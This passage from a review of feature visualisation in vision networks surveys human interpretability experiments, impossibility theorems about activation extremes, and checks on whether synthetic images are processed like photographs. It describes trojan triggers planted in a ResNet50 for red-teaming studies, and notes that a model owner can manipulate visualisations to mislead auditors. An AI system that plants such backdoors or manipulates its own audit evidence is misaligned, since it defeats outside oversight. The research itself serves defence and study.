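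The close match with human accuracy also reveals a weakness of the task. DreamSim only compares how images look, with no access to the network's weights or to any theory of the unit, yet it predicts very well which units people will get right. A high score may therefore mean that the images that most activate a unit look alike, and not that anyone knows why they activate it. Dreyer and colleagues similarly computed how clearly a feature's dataset examples share a theme, and checked their measure against people's judgements. Such scores are useful for finding units worth studying. Training networks to maximise them is riskier because, as Zimmermann and colleagues themselves warn, it could produce networks that score well but remain hard to understand.

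### Right answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem, with the weakly exciting references. If these all show corn and one of the queries does too, the other query must be the right answer, whatever the unit responds to. To measure how often this helps, they reran the 2023 task but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit.

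People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. With proper dataset examples, accuracy in 2023 was 83% and 80%, so the strong references added about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer. The transformer gained more despite its lower raw accuracy, which means that raw accuracy is not a safe way to compare networks. The comparison of synthetic images with dataset examples is less affected because both used the same networks, but some of the 82% in the first experiment probably came from elimination.

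Colin and colleagues proposed two tasks in which people can't find the answer by eliminating a wrong option. In one, people click where they expect a feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

In the clicking task, a score of 50 means that the clicked spot was only of average importance. The median score was 86 for a ViT-B trained with labels, about 80 for DINOv3 and CLIP, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although its scores were among the lowest. Features active in a small area were easier to understand than diffuse ones, though this correlation is based on only six networks.

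These are the most recent large human tests of visual explanations, and they show that people can learn a good deal about features in current transformers. It is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed, because every participant saw a MACO image alongside nine real photographs from the dataset, which had heatmaps marking where the feature was active. Many people may have needed only the photographs and heatmaps.

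### Finding planted faults

Predicting what a unit does is rarely the final goal, so a more practical test is whether pictures help people find out what is wrong with a network. Nobody knows the full answer in advance for real faults, so in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet50. Each fault, called a trojan, makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger is present.

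They planted three types by changing a small fraction of the training images or their labels:

| Type | Example of a trigger | Wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in the photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

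The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each map correlated with the true position of the patch, and compared the result with that of a simple edge detector. Most methods did not clearly beat the edge detector. Plain gradients and a few others did slightly better than it on average, and only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, beat it consistently.

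Pixel correlation is a harsh measure, because a map that marked only the emoji's eyes and mouth could correctly show what the network relies on and still score poorly. But the attribution methods also had a big advantage, because they were given photographs that contained the trigger. Somebody looking for an unknown fault has no such photographs, and an attribution map can only mark what is already in the image.

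Methods that synthesise images don't need such photographs. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that generate possible triggers, seven from earlier work and two of their own. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for each trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method reached an average of 50% correct answers, and none worked on the style trojans.

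The Fourier method showed no convincing sign of success, whether it visualised the wrong class's score or hidden units that feed into it. Visualising the same class scores worked much better when a small network generated the image's colours, and was among the best approaches. The difference therefore came from the way of producing the image.

The other leading methods search for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into many different photographs. This suits the task better than ordinary feature visualisation, where the surest way to raise the cicada score is to draw a cicada. A fork may therefore never appear in the image, even if the search works perfectly. Part of the Fourier method's failure may reflect what it was designed to show.

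*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network. The best earlier method had helped people identify 49% of the triggers, and an entry that trained an image generator to produce patches did better. Entrants also had to name the triggers of four secret trojans, using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, counting "flowerpot" as correct.

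For a third entry, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow used feature visualisation with weak regularisation and a diversity term. They identified three trojans but mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. They had found that maximising the class score directly tended to hide the trojans behind the class's normal features, so they maximised a cosine similarity instead.

Both entries that found every trigger compared the faulty network with one that had no trojans, but someone investigating a real fault usually has no clean copy. One of the two also produced no pictures, only a ranked list of words to which the faulty network was unusually sensitive. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because networks tend to learn the link between trigger and answer very strongly. The competition shows that synthetic images can lead skilled people to a fault they don't know about,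 but it is weaker evidence of how often that would happen in practice.

### Whether the tests favour dataset examples

Supporters of feature visualisation can fairly object that the original task favours dataset examples, because these and the query images all come from ImageNet. A participant can match a photograph of a spotted dog with other photographs of spotted dogs, and DreamSim's success suggests that such matching is often enough to answer correctly. With synthetic images, participants have to recognise the same spots in an unfamiliar style.

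The covering task supports this objection, because dataset examples lost their advantage once both queries came from the same photograph. Dataset examples also helped little in Hamblin and colleagues' test, where the query photographs had quite different codes. So the gap between 82% and 92% probably overstates how much more people understand from real images. But neither result shows that standard synthetic images lead to better understanding, because they only matched dataset examples in the covering task, and Hamblin and colleagues tested accentuated photographs instead.

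The extreme query images made the task easy, and accuracy fell with both dataset examples and synthetic images when the pairs were harder. If anything, the easy pairs made synthetic images look more helpful than they are, since they were almost useless at the 99th percentile.

A stronger defence is that most of these experiments tested only the 2017 Fourier method, which Olah and colleagues developed mainly on GoogLeNet. MACO did better in the covering task, and a different way of generating the image did better on the planted faults. A negative result for the Fourier method therefore doesn't show that feature visualisation fails in general. But a researcher choosing an aid today needs to know whether the newer images work better than dataset examples, which are much easier to produce, and none of these experiments compares how well the two help people predict what hidden units do.

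Zhou and colleagues' guided diffusion would suit such a comparison well. It can produce images at a chosen level of activation, so the reference images could match the activation of the harder query images instead of always showing extreme activation. In a fair trial, the other group would see real photographs from the same range of activation.

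## Do the pictures show how a network processes real images?

A picture can help people predict a unit's responses even if it excites the unit in an unusual way. A synthetic "cat" might score highly as a cat because of eyes and whiskers scattered over the whole frame, whereas photographs score highly because of fur, paws and ears in the usual places. The picture would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this problem and proved limits on what anyone can infer about a unit from its highest and lowest activations.

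### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested class units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because we know what each of those units should respond to. They ran photographs of each class, and visualisations of it made with the 2017 Fourier method, through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. If the network processes a cat visualisation the way it processes photographs of cats, both should activate largely the same units in the layers leading to the cat score.

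They compared images by Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts each image's activations by size and then compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For each layer, let r_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_diff the average for photographs of different classes, and r_vis the average for a visualisation and a photograph of its class. The scaled similarity is

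(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

For example, if r_same is 0.30, r_diff is 0.20 and r_vis is 0.22, the result is 0.2. A result of 1 means that the visualisation resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

Comparing all the ImageNet validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and computed a fraction of the possible correlations. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified.

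The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The late rise is unsurprising, because the search raises the class score directly and the last layers compute that score. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images.

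### Other reasons for a low similarity

Some differences in processing may be harmless. A line drawing of a cat lacks the texture of a photograph, so it must activate the early layers differently, yet it shows very well what a cat looks like. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but they object that the similarity in processing stays low well into the middle of the network, where a good visualisation should share more than edges and colours with the photographs.

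They also considered whether any unusual image would produce the same result. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs of the same 1,000 categories, on which standard networks are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate. NINCO contains only objects outside those categories. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So a moderate change in the kind of photograph does not explain the result.

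However, this control pairs two images from the same unusual collection, whereas the main test pairs a synthetic image with a photograph. Comparing photographs with drawings of the same class would be fairer. If recognisable drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be weak evidence that a picture is uninformative.

The layout of the image also matters, because the test compares activations position by position. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations are (1, 8, 6, 2) for one photograph and (2, 9, 5, 1) for another, with the object in the middle of both. Their rank correlation is 0.8. A visualisation with the same pattern at the edges might give (9, 2, 1, 7), which has correlations of −0.8 and −0.6 with the photographs. The channel's average activation is still similar for all three images, at 4.25, 4.25 and 4.75. Visualisations often repeat a pattern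 across the frame, while photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so layout could account for part of the gap. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing the images would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

Correlations also do not show whether the class score depends on the units that differ. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of attribution methods, measures the similarity of activations and uses a separate intervention to test what the output depends on. A comparable test for visualisations would silence the channels on which the cat score of photographs most depends. If the visualisation's cat score also fell sharply, the photographs and the visualisation would share a mechanism despite the low correlation.

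The check shows that standard class visualisations produce unusual activations through most of InceptionV1, but it doesn't show which of the differences matter. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The check also did not cover hidden units, which researchers most need pictures for.

Inversion has an advantage over activation maximisation here. If a reconstruction has exactly the same code as a photograph in one layer, every later layer receives the same input and computes the same activations, so only earlier layers can differ. Activation maximisation raises a single number, so the rest of the layer may not match its response to any photograph.

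### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that a better search cannot solve the problem in general, even if it always finds the true maximum.

Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activation values. They count the viewer as understanding the unit only if the viewer can use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x. The viewer may use any rule to make the prediction.

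Always guessing the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum requires no pictures and is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that, without strong further knowledge about f, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

This is because very different functions can have the same extremes. Take an image with a single pixel x, between 0 and 1, and two units that compute x¹⁰ and x^0.1. Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5, the first unit's activation is about 0.001 and the second's is about 0.93. A viewer who sees only the visualisations must make the same prediction for both units, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them. The viewer cannot even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. As the first exponent grows and the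 second shrinks towards 0, the two activations approach 0 and 1, and the unavoidable error approaches 0.5. A viewer who always guessed 0.5 would never be wrong by more than that, even without seeing the visualisations.

The proof uses the same construction for any pair of extremes. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme images, then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs first and reaches the maximum by the halfway point, so the two differ there by the full range. Both functions are piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute them exactly.

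### Which assumptions would help

Geirhos and colleagues then asked how much a viewer would need to know about f beforehand to predict its value exactly, to predict it approximately, or to tell only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The answers for exact and approximate prediction are the same throughout.

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the viewer reliably predict its value? | Can the viewer tell which extreme it is closer to? |
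|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
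| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the rate of change helps only if it is tight. If f is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and can change by at most 1 per unit of x, it has to be the straight line between those points. If it can change by at most 2 per unit, its value at x = 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1. Convexity helps slightly, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, but the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range.

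The result for linear functions with several inputs is the most surprising. Take two units with two pixels each:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and g(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9.

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The extremes lie at corners of the permitted range, and which corner depends only on the sign of each weight, not its size.

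Geirhos and colleagues point out that this particular failure comes from the limits on pixel values. If the search instead fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the image that most activates a linear unit is proportional to the unit's weights. The images for f and g would then be proportional to (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.9), which are easy to tell apart. A regulariser can therefore make a visualisation more informative as well as more natural, at least for linear units.

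The only reliable cases in the table are a constant and a straight line, which two points determine, and neither describes a unit in a vision network.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems show that for any unit there could be another with the same extremes and very different behaviour, but they do not show that training on photographs produces such pairs. The row on trained networks does not show this either, because its proof constructs a dataset for each of the two functions that would make that function the best possible solution. Training on ImageNet, by contrast, might favour units whose extremes are more informative.

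Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn through ordinary training. They leave open how often this happens, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

The theorems also measure a prediction by its error on the worst possible input. Almost all arrangements of pixels look like random noise, so a viewer could fail on some of them and still predict the responses to photographs well. People also use more than the pixel values of a visualisation. When they see fur in one, they guess that other images with fur will excite the unit. This assumes that the unit responds similarly to images that look similar, which is a kind of limit on how fast its response can change.

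This assumption is often right for strong activations, since synthetic images did help people in Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorems, because a viewer who is right about one unit would be wrong about another with the same extremes, and cannot tell in advance which of the two they are looking at. Although that is true of any single unit, testing many randomly chosen units shows how often such guesses succeed in a given network, which is usually what a researcher needs to know.

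The same line of experiments also supports the main warning from the theorems. In the networks tested, synthetic images of the extremes hardly helped people understand the activations that less extreme photographs produced.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started searches from real photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, the distance between the search path and a straight line, was unrelated to how easily people interpreted the units (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the result depended on the measure and the number of steps included.

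These findings don't justify replacing synthetic images with dataset examples. Dataset examples automatically pass the layer-by-layer check because they are photographs, but the theorems also apply to them. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks and differ everywhere else.

### Newer methods and the check

*Feature Accentuation* repeated the check in 2024 with a different correlation measure. Unlike ordinary visualisations, accentuated photographs passed. They also exceeded the supposed ceiling, because their activations correlated more closely with those of other photographs of the class than those photographs' activations did with each other.

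This can happen because accentuation exaggerates what the photographs in a class have in common. Suppose that the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part S that the whole class shares and an unrelated part N of its own, both with a variance of 1. Two photographs then have a correlation of 1/2. If accentuation doubles the shared part, the activations become 2S + N, and their correlation with another photograph rises to 2/(√5 × √2) ≈ 0.63. The accentuated image is therefore closer to a typical photograph in the class than most of the other photographs are.

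Accentuation also has an advantage in this test, because it starts from a photograph and penalises changes to the activations in an early layer. Strengthening this penalty made similarity excellent in the early layers but worse in the late ones, and removing it made the results more like those of ordinary visualisations. The test therefore confirms that the penalty works, but it doesn't show that accentuated images explain more.

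The same caution applies to VITAL, which matches the activations of real images in several layers. For five dog breeds, Görgün and colleagues mapped the activations just before the class scores. Visualisations made with the Fourier method all landed at one point, far from any photograph, while VITAL's images each fell in the middle of the correct breed's cluster. This is not independent evidence, because VITAL optimises for this kind of match.

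Görgün and colleagues also compared finished pictures for 90 inner units of ResNet50 with the 50 ImageNet images that excite each unit most. The synthetic picture excited the unit more in about 31% of comparisons for the Fourier method, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. So the Fourier method and MACO, which are designed to maximise an activation, usually produced pictures that excited the unit less than its best real images did. This may be because both methods worked on random crops rather than the whole picture. It is therefore worth checking how strongly a finished visualisation excites the unit before interpreting it.

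Networks may not process even realistic generated images the way they process real ones. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a counterpart to each of a set of scene photographs, with the same objects. They compared activations in the last hidden layer of an Inception V3 network. Units associated with an object in the photograph were more active for the real image in 66% of comparisons when the generator worked from a text description, and in 74% when it redrew the photograph and kept its layout.

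The difference seemed even larger, at 92 to 96%, for units that the real photograph had activated to at least 80% of their maximum. This figure is less reliable than the first two, because units chosen for their high response to one image will seem to respond weakly to almost any other, including another photograph. The first two figures suggest that visualisations from diffusion models need the layer-by-layer check as much as older ones do. The main experiments with Zhou and colleagues' guided diffusion matched only the activation of the chosen feature.

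A picture could score highly on the check and still mislead viewers about what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without revealing that the cow is irrelevant. Conversely, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that a visualisation may have to depart from natural images to expose a false cue the network relies on, and would then score worse on measures of closeness to real images. In the cow example, a picture of grass alone would be more useful, even if its activations were less like those of cow photographs.

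### Exploring, confirming and auditing

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They advise researchers always to combine it with other methods, such as dataset examples, and to run the layer-by-layer check on any new visualisation method. They suggest seeking stronger guarantees either by abandoning activation maximisation or by building networks whose structure makes the extremes more informative.

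The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 already followed the first part of this advice, using other methods to test what the pictures suggested. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside diffusion models, also shows each synthesised picture alongside dataset examples and the effect of strengthening the feature. But it judges the results by eye, on the grounds that no accepted measure of interpretability exists yet.

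Using feature visualisation in outside audits requires more caution. Nguyen and colleagues proposed in a 2019 survey that it be part of testing AI applications. But a model's owner can make the visualisations misleading without changing the model's normal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider the method unreliable for a regulator or other third party that did not train the model. Adding dataset examples may not be enough, because they can be manipulated too.

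Such an auditor can still use a picture to form a hypothesis and test it on altered photographs, as Goh and colleagues did with dollar signs and piggy banks. The result does not depend on whether the picture was accurate. Harmless-looking pictures give the auditor no comparable hypothesis to test, so they should not count as evidence that the model is safe.
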